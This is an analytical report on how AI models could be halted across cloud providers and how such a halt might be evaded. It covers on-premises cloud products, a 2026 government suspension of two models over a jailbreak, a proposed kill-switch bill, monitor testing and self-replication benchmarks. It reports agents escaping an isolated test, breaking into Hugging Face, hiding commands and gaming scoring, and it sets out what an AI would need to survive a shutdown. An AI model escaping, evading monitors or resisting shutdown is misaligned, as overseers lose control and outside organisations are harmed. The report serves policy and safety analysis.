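A carrier can quickly disconnect its own line, but not anyone else's. Cutting off an office with fibre from two carriers and a mobile backup would take three disconnections, probably under three separate orders. Even the slowest connection, if left running, could keep the service online, because a language model's answers are only text. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of 100 people, at about four bytes per token, takes 0.16 megabits a second. An ordinary mobile connection could carry that even if overhead made the traffic ten times larger.

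Electricity suppliers generally disconnect customers only for unpaid bills, a physical danger or an official order, and they may have to give weeks of notice before disconnecting over a debt. A site with backup power can keep running after disconnection. Batteries typically last the few minutes it takes a generator to start. At 1,500 watts, the server uses 36 kilowatt-hours a day. A small generator burns roughly 0.4 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 200-litre drum would last about two weeks.

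A judge can order the owner to shut down a server, even one with generators and spare carriers. If the owner refuses, police may be able to enter the building and take the machines, along with the copy of the weights on their disks. This requires knowing the address and having a law that permits the order.

### Cloud hardware on the customer's premises

All three hyperscalers sell versions of their clouds that run in a customer's building. If the company had bought one of these from provider A as its standby, A's halt might also affect the machines in the cage.

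AWS Outposts are racks and servers that Amazon owns and places with the customer. Azure Local is Microsoft's software on servers that the customer supplies. Google Distributed Cloud comes in several versions, of which the "connected" one normally stays in contact with Google. AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance*, Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ* and Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* describe what happens when each loses that contact:

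| Product | Software already running | What fails first |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Outposts racks | Continues, with no stated limit | Commands to start and stop machines |
| Azure Local | Virtual machines continue, with no stated limit | Features that rely on Azure; after 30 days, the customer can't create new virtual machines |
| Google Distributed Cloud connected | Continues for up to 7 days | Normal remote control, software updates and hardware repair |

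Google Cloud doesn't specify whether software stops on the eighth day or only loses guaranteed support. Containers on Azure Local are more fragile than its virtual machines. A Kubernetes cluster there relies on certificates valid for 30 days. Microsoft warns that the cluster may stop working when they expire, in which case the customer has to delete and rebuild it.

Losing contact also limits the vendor. According to AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes*, the control plane for an Outpost is in Amazon's own region, and commands to stop machines fail while the connection is down. To halt the workload, Amazon would have to stop the machines before cutting the connection, and a customer that expected this could disconnect the Outpost first.

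Under its service terms, AWS may end a customer's use of an Outpost after a breach and remove the hardware, with prior notice only "where practicable". The customer must let Amazon's staff in promptly. But the customer controls the door, the power and the network, so a customer that refused entry could presumably keep the machines running until a court intervened.

A power cut during a disconnection affects the products differently. By default, one of Google's machines that restarts while disconnected can't rejoin its cluster, because it can't refresh its authentication key. The customer can allow such restarts in advance, but for no more than seven days, according to Google Cloud (2025). On Amazon's Outposts, some workloads can recover automatically from a power failure without contact with Amazon, according to AWS's *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance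 store* (2024). A brief power cut could therefore keep software on Google's machines offline until the connection returns, while similar software on an Outpost might be back within minutes.

The vendors wrote these rules mainly for accidents such as a cut cable. A vendor that deliberately suspended a customer while the connection still worked could do more than such an accident would, because it could send commands as well as withhold them.

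#### Versions that need no connection

Microsoft and Google also sell versions that can stay disconnected permanently. These appeal to governments and armed forces, some of which want protection from this kind of halt.

Microsoft's version, called disconnected operations, runs the control plane on at least three of the customer's own machines. It sends Microsoft registration data only during setup and licence renewal. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could run large AI models this way. Microsoft has no remote connection through which to stop such a system once it is running. It could refuse to renew the licence, though it's unclear how much would then stop working.

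Microsoft has more control before the sale. Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn't*, an opinion piece from 2026, reports that customers need written approval and must show a business need. It also reports that the February release could use only about one rack of hardware and that Kubernetes failed when the system was fully disconnected. A multi-rack version existed, but it needed a permanent connection to Microsoft. In April, Microsoft released a version of Azure Local for larger deployments, so some of these limits may have eased. Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, still called the requirements burdensome in July.

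Google designed its rival product from the start to run disconnected. According to Computer Weekly, Google has won contracts for it with the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO and the German armed forces. An order to Google wouldn't switch off an AI system on one of those installations, so another government that wanted to stop it would probably have to persuade the customer running it.

Amazon is less accommodating with Outposts. It tells its sales partners that Outposts are not meant to run offline and that customers should give reasonable assurances that they will keep them connected. Software on an Outpost may keep running through a disconnection, but a customer who wants to operate permanently without Amazon would do better with ordinary servers.

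### How much space and power does the model need?

Training a frontier model takes so much power that few sites can supply it. A 50-megawatt cluster running only on diesel generators would burn roughly 300,000 litres a day, about ten road tankers' worth. Some large sites burn gas in their own turbines, but they usually depend on a pipeline company. The owner also needs planning permission and normally a large grid connection, so the authorities can find out where the site is and who runs it. Because a site this large often has its own substation, the electricity supplier may be able to cut it off without blacking out the neighbours.

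Serving a finished model to many users takes less power but still requires a proper data centre. An eight-GPU B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so 1,000 accelerators in such servers need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Many colocation buildings can supply that much in total, but not in a small space. Nvidia's newest racks can draw more than 100 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling, which many older buildings lack. Even Azure Local customers with GPUs have to spread the load across several partly filled racks, according to Computer Weekly.

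A single copy needs far less. The one-trillion-parameter model from the earlier transfer examples fits on one of those B200 servers, and an ordinary office building can supply the 14 kilowatts it needs. One copy can serve only a limited number of people, but that may be enough for a criminal group, or for an AI system that needs to run only itself. The example company's 14-gigabyte model needs only one GPU. Workloads this small can run in too many places for anyone to check them all, so halting one depends on the owner cooperating or somebody finding the address.

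## Can an order to the model's developer stop it on every cloud at once?

If a developer decides who may use its AI model, a government can order the developer to withdraw it everywhere, without approaching each company whose machines run it. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline worldwide that evening.

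### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic sold Fable 5 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

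On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Friday 12 June then went as follows, in Eastern time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
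| Early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control directive reaches Anthropic |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |

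Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the directive. *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a page on the outage tracker Pingoru, lists Amazon's notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June. The notice covered "all users in all regions" but didn't give the time requests began to fail.

Only Amazon's notice has a known time, so it is harder to say when Google and Microsoft cut access. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable throughout its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June but did not give the time (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft had also offered Fable through Foundry, its service for hosted models. On 30 June Anthropic promised to re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it had clearly gone offline on all three.

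Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the directive had not ordered a general shutdown.

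On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. It withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments such as giving officials earlier access to powerful new models. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

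### Was the order justified?

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

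Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set by statute, and it complained that the letter gave no details of the threat.

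Anthropic later gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

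The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. The government may have known something it didn't publish. The government also got roughly what it had asked for, since Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

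The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export rules cover sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner, but a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, though handing over the weights probably would be one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

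A customer sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had objected to the controls but chosen to comply. A developer that expected to win in court might have kept its model online.

### Why one order was enough

Customers could get Fable from several sellers, but they never held its weights, and Anthropic decided whether the sellers could offer it. A business that had arranged access through both Amazon and Google to protect itself against an outage would have lost both.

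The order also worked because Anthropic obeyed it. The company probably did so because of the threat of penalties, since it had not done what officials wanted that morning or within the 90 minutes they gave it at lunchtime.

The platforms then did what Anthropic asked. Amazon revoked access, and so did companies further down the chain. Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway connects programmers to many models, announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had suspended Fable for all its users. Amazon had raised the alarm itself, so it presumably needed no persuading. A platform that thought the order was wrong, or that answered to a government opposed to it, might have been slower.

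Amazon would have achieved much less by acting alone. It could presumably have dropped Fable from its own service on Thursday night, but customers could then have switched to Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself.

The halt also affected software on machines that none of these companies controlled. An agent running on a customer's own server would have failed at its next request to Fable unless its owner had set up a backup. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a routing system like Slack's could have moved the work to one of them.

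However, Anthropic had withdrawn access and still had the weights, which made it easy to restore the model once the government allowed it. Withdrawing access would also have been no use if somebody else had already obtained a copy.

The shutdown took four to five hours from when the directive arrived, or most of a day from the first requests. Some of that time was spent arguing, as Amodei was still talking to officials after they told him the controls were coming. This is quick for a government but slow compared with software such as SkyServe, which can start a new copy of a small model in minutes.

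A second order of this kind might stop less, because some governments now have a strong reason to try to replace American models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and the British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been using Fable when it disappeared. Both worried about depending on technology that another country can switch off. Replacing American models will take governments far longer than Railway took to repair its routing.

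### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the directive, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a shutdown power designed for AI. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law". These are the main provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the text that Lieu posted:

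| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Systems it covers | AI systems whose development took computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies it covers | Those that operate such a system or a product containing one, offer it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Abilities they must keep | To stop the model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down |
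| Reports | Within 15 days of learning of a serious incident |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders |

Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them every year. The bill would require the department to consider a graduated system, in which a company might first slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version.

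The homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. They would also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

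The company would have to act as soon as practicable, warn users where it could, and confirm to the secretary that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check that it had, for instance by audit or inspection. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records. This helps investigators work out what went wrong, but it also leaves a complete copy of the model that somebody could restart or steal.

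For a company that only just meets the revenue test, one day of the larger fine equals about two weeks of income from the model. But the secretary can impose it only after notice and a hearing, so in an emergency the government would still depend on the company complying.

#### What the bill leaves out

Lieu and Moran say their bill addresses the problems behind two incidents, but it may not apply to either. In the first, the Fable affair, a user who tricked a model into finding software flaws did not clearly cause any of the incidents the bill lists, and nobody has shown that the jailbreak did serious damage. In the second, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether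 it would cover an incident that began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stops applying once a model escapes the test.

The revenue test creates another gap. Fable came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Anthropic's operation of Fable until 2027 at the earliest. Homeland Security could probably fix this when it writes the definitions.

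The most important omission for a multi-cloud workload is the provider that only rents out machines. The duties fall on companies that operate a model and offer it to others, so such a provider would have no duty to stop a customer's model or to find out whether the customer was running one. Amazon might be covered because it sells access to models through Bedrock, but not just because it rents out GPUs. The government would not be able to shut down a model itself either. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers.

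Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and run them on GPUs rented from a neocloud. If the secretary orders the developer to shut the model down, the developer can do so on every cloud it uses and truthfully confirm that it has complied, while the stolen copy keeps running. The bill imposes no duty on the thieves, because they don't earn $500 million from the model, or on the neocloud, because it doesn't operate the model. The same problem would arise if an AI system copied itself. The bill lists a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as grounds for an emergency order, but the order would still go to the developer, which may no longer be able to stop the copy. Officials would need other laws to make the neocloud act.

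Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly against cyber intrusions. He also told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He seems too pessimistic about cases in which the developer still controls every copy, because in one evening in June a government used a much less suitable law to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people. His doubts are more convincing when the model has already escaped.

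The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### Developers' own shutdown systems

A developer can obey an emergency order only if it has built a way to stop its models, and it may need to stop them long before any official orders it to. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes what several companies have built so far.

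OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because a confused or overworked team will stop the agent rather than let it continue. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

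OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, so it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack.

Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage at all. No shutdown procedure helps with an attack that nobody detects. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, describes 40 simulated attacks, each shown to the company's monitoring system ten times. The system caught eight of them every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, and its monitoring may have improved since. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown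 weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Salesforce, which makes business software, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch through its MuleSoft division. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This could work whichever cloud the agent runs on, provided that the services it uses check those credentials. According to Salesforce's own description, the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

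These systems have the same limit as the June directive. OpenAI can monitor a model on any cloud where OpenAI runs it, but it can't pause a stolen copy on somebody else's machine or read that copy's reasoning.

### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and an order to the developer can do very little about copies people already have. The small company behind chat.example.com built its service on such a model. If a government ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the developer could close its own online service and delete the official download. The company's copies, at provider A and in its locked cage, would keep answering users. The company doesn't need the developer's permission to run them, and the developer may not know they exist.

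Some of these copies run on ordinary hardware. In November 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B model on his laptop. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the model's 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes. If Alibaba stopped offering the model, Willison could keep using his copy without an internet connection.

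In the Fable affair, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, and Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. If Anthropic's tests are right, the abilities that alarmed officials were already available in a model that no American order could recall. Commerce could have written to Moonshot, but the Chinese company had little reason to obey and could not have retrieved the downloads even if it had wanted to. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

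An order could still reduce the use of an open model. The largest open models need a server with several expensive GPUs, so many people use them through companies that host them. A government could write to each of those companies, and a few letters might cut off most users. But anyone determined to keep a copy would still have one, and those are the people such an order would most need to reach.

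The AI Kill Switch Act barely addresses this problem. It probably wouldn't cover a developer that publishes weights but sells no online service, while one that does both would have to be able to shut down its own service. The bill directs Homeland Security to consider how developers make weights available when it decides whom to cover. But the department couldn't usefully require developers to be able to shut down every downloaded copy, because none can. Such a rule would in effect forbid covered companies from publishing weights, and it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

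## What if the operator resists, or is the AI itself?

An order to a developer can't stop a stolen copy of its model. The people running the copy will ignore the order, or the AI may be running itself. There is little experience of chasing an AI system from one cloud to another, but police and technology companies have chased criminals this way for years.

### Taking down criminal networks

Many online criminals rely on botnets, large groups of computers they have infected with malware. The infected computers contact the criminals' servers for instructions. These servers are spread across hosting companies in many countries, so no single company can shut down the whole network. The operations below tried to take down many hosts or web addresses at once. Three of the targets were botnets, and the fourth, Lumma, was a password-stealing program that criminals rented out.

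| Target | Who acted | What they took | Arrests at the time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trickbot, October 2020 | Microsoft and several security companies, under a US court order | 120 of 128 servers | None | Within weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police from eight countries | Several hundred servers, and control of the infected computers | Two people in Ukraine | After about nine and a half months |
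| DanaBot, May 2025 | Police from seven countries, in Operation Endgame | Part of a haul of about 300 servers and 650 domain names | None of the alleged leaders | After about six months |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Microsoft, the US Justice Department and Europol | About 2,300 domain names | None | Within weeks |

Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 Trickbot servers they first identified, and then 58 of the 59 that the operators added as replacements. But a new version was circulating in November, and by February 2021 the security company Check Point ranked Trickbot the most common malware in the world. The operators still had their code, their money and many of the infected computers, so they needed only new command servers, which can run on almost any cheap machine.

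Emotet stayed away longer, probably because the police took over the infected computers as well as the servers. They redirected those computers to police machines and, in April 2021, sent them an update that removed Emotet. Its operators had to build a new network, which they did in November by installing Emotet on computers still controlled by Trickbot, a botnet that had survived its own takedown.

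All four targets came back. Acting everywhere on the same days may have helped against Emotet and DanaBot, which took months to return. But Lumma lost its domains just as suddenly, and the security company Trend Micro reported that it was close to its old level of activity by July. Recovery seems to depend more on how much the operators had left than on how many servers they lost.

Arrests have had mixed results. The two people arrested in Ukraine had allegedly maintained Emotet's servers rather than led the group. US agents arrested a Trickbot programmer in February 2021, but the botnet ran for another year before its operators retired it. Arresting people also doesn't remove software that is already public. The three men behind Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers, pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had published its code the year before, and other criminals kept building botnets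 from it. Downloadable model weights would pose the same problem.

These are only a few cases, and much of the evidence comes from the companies and police forces that ran the operations. Still, it's fairly clear that a resisting operator who keeps the software and some money can replace servers faster than most authorities can get court orders.

#### Hosts that change their names

Sometimes the hosting company itself resists. On 20 May 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Stark Industries, a host it linked to Russian cyberattacks, and on its two owners. The press had reported the planned sanctions beforehand. By the end of the month the business was operating as THE.Hosting under a Dutch company, according to the security firm Recorded Future, and its network addresses had moved to other companies.

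The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company, on 1 July 2025. Within about three weeks, the security firm Silent Push saw Aeza's IP addresses moving to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The Treasury did not sanction Hypercore, which it called a front for Aeza, until 19 November.

Sanctions apply to named people and companies, so a host can gain weeks or months by operating under a new name. Seizing its servers disrupts it more. In February 2025 Dutch police seized 127 servers belonging to Zservers, a host used by ransomware gangs, in the same week that the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on it. If a government asked every host to stop a dangerous AI system, some of them would be companies like Zservers, whose customers pay them to ignore such requests.

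### Can an AI system copy itself?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills an AI would need to act as its own operator. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of storage, installing them on other machines, and staying there for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models on them.

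The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on nine of them when tested on the hardest versions. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud machines and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

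AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows that success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025 for the two best models. The tests use simplified, controlled environments and mostly examine each skill separately. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete the whole sequence undetected, which AISI thought unlikely. AISI had also not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted.

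Copying weights is the easy part if nothing protects them. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) told two open models, each with access to its own files, to make working copies of themselves. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in nine. Neither model had to rent a machine, pay for it or avoid detection.

All these models are now old, so current ones would probably score higher. It is harder to say whether they could complete the whole sequence against a real provider's defences.

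### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, in a research environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, using machines and accounts that belonged to several other organisations.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and read the records largely with AI tools, which they admit were often unreliable. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The case is therefore evidence about how AI agents get round barriers, but not about how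 an AI would behave if it were trying to avoid a shutdown.

#### Who could stop which part?

OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed list of events. The main parts of the operation ran in these places:

| Part | Where it ran | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models and agents | OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI | It began stopping the tests on 19 July |
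| An outside base for issuing commands | A customer's container on Modal, a cloud company | The customer or Modal | Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it |
| Stored files and credentials | A user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | The user or that company | OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove the files after 19 July |
| Footholds inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own systems | Hugging Face | It cut off the agents by 13 July |

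The agents also used ordinary public websites, such as one that takes screenshots of pages. They got into the Organization 1 account with credentials that had already leaked online. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services, two of which the agents only read from. A company whose service is used this way may see nothing unusual except that a legitimate customer's account is busy.

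According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through monitoring that uses AI to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal secrets from Hugging Face's systems.

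Hugging Face could protect its own machines without knowing who was attacking it. It was probably also lucky, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish.

The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish the attackers' commands from a request for help with hacking, so the models refused to process them. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. No developer can withdraw an open model, which is a problem for anyone trying to stop it, but here the model let the defenders do in hours what would usually have taken them days.

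#### How long did OpenAI take?

Hugging Face's defence did not affect the agents still running at OpenAI, which had missed earlier chances to stop them. On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and using internal software as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents crashed that software by overloading it. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again, having found a different route through the rebuilt version.

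OpenAI's next important alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. This time the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 14:43 they began reading 956 secrets from the company's cloud credential store, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. If the agents had used the monitoring tool's credentials to disable it, the halt might have taken longer.

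OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, credited its own security team with discovering the activity. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, cited people who said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any. OpenAI's technical report gives a similar order of events. It says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, and connected the two incidents on 20 July, when files from the Organization 1 account turned out to hold Hugging Face's credentials.

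Stopping the tests took much less time than finding every version of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had restricted access to the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, it found and stopped one more version, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI had missed this version even though it was cooperating and searching its own systems.

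Some of the agents that attacked OpenAI on 19 July came from a different model. They regained administrator control using keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Halting every running copy may therefore not be enough if a later system can use what those copies left behind, so whoever carries out the halt also has to clear storage and replace keys.

The records investigators use to find such things may not be fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different records, but a company that suspects an AI of resisting should keep logs where the AI can't write to them.

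Besides its new monitor and 30-minute rule, OpenAI is building a tool to find and stop tests across the whole company.

#### Did the models escape?

OpenAI's list of key events does not include any copying of its models' weights to another provider, and gives no reason to think it happened. The agents took credentials, test files and source code. They ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models that generated those commands ran at OpenAI.

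Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the attack, which calls the base on Modal an "external launchpad" and reports about 17,600 recovered actions. An operation this large could spread over several companies and still depend completely on one. When OpenAI stopped the models, programs they had left elsewhere might have kept running for a while but would have received no new instructions.

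This makes the incident less alarming than an escape, but also weak evidence of how an escape would unfold. A stolen model on rented GPUs would have kept running after 19 July. Hugging Face would have been in much the same position either way, since it defended itself for days without knowing whose model it was facing.

### What an AI would need to keep going

To survive a halt by moving between providers, an AI system would need its weights, accelerators to run them, money to rent the machines or stolen access to them, and an identity that a provider accepts. A defender could stop it by denying it any one of these everywhere, but each is easier to deny in some places than in others.

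The weights are easiest to protect before they leave the developer's machines. The developer can encrypt them, limit which programs may read them and restrict how fast data can leave. At the 10 gigabits a second assumed earlier, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in 13 minutes. At one megabit a second it would take about three months, giving the developer many chances to notice. The example company's 14-gigabyte model would still take only about 31 hours, so speed limits protect large models much better than small ones. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits.

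In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that securing weights in practice still needs significant effort. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. They also list the more ambitious idea of making models run only on particular hardware, so that someone who stole the weights would still need the right machines. In their assessment, nobody has even a working prototype.

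Once a copy of the model is out, its main constraint is access to accelerators, which is the biggest difference between an AI and a botnet. Trickbot's operators could put a command server almost anywhere, but a one-terabyte model needs about 16 H100s working together, and infected laptops and cameras can't take their place. Whoever runs the data centre can switch the H100s off, and a shortage makes them hard to replace. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres or tracking chip shipments, but they are much less optimistic about monitoring consumer hardware, which can already run small models.

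Renting 16 H100s at the October price of $2.74 an hour each costs about $1,050 a day. A system with no savings would have to earn, steal or be given that much every day, and providers, banks and payment companies could each refuse to handle the money. One H100 is enough for the 14-gigabyte model and costs about $66 a day, which an AI could plausibly earn through ordinary online work.

An AI could also use machines that somebody else is paying for. The agents at Hugging Face needed no money or identities of their own because they found other people's credentials, including 14 working keys to Hugging Face accounts in one public dataset. Know-your-customer checks do little against this, since the provider has already checked the real customer. The customer and the provider have to notice the misuse, cancel the credentials and stop whatever the intruder started. A sudden bill for 16 GPUs should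 attract attention sooner than a few stored files would, unless the customer already rents thousands of GPUs.

A human accomplice could supply all four. Someone who sympathised with the system, or hoped to profit from it, could store the weights, rent the GPUs and sign the contract in their own name. The provider would see an ordinary paying customer. The authorities would again be looking for a person who could replace servers as Trickbot's operators did, though each replacement would need scarce GPUs rather than just any cheap server.

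## What would a halt across all providers require?

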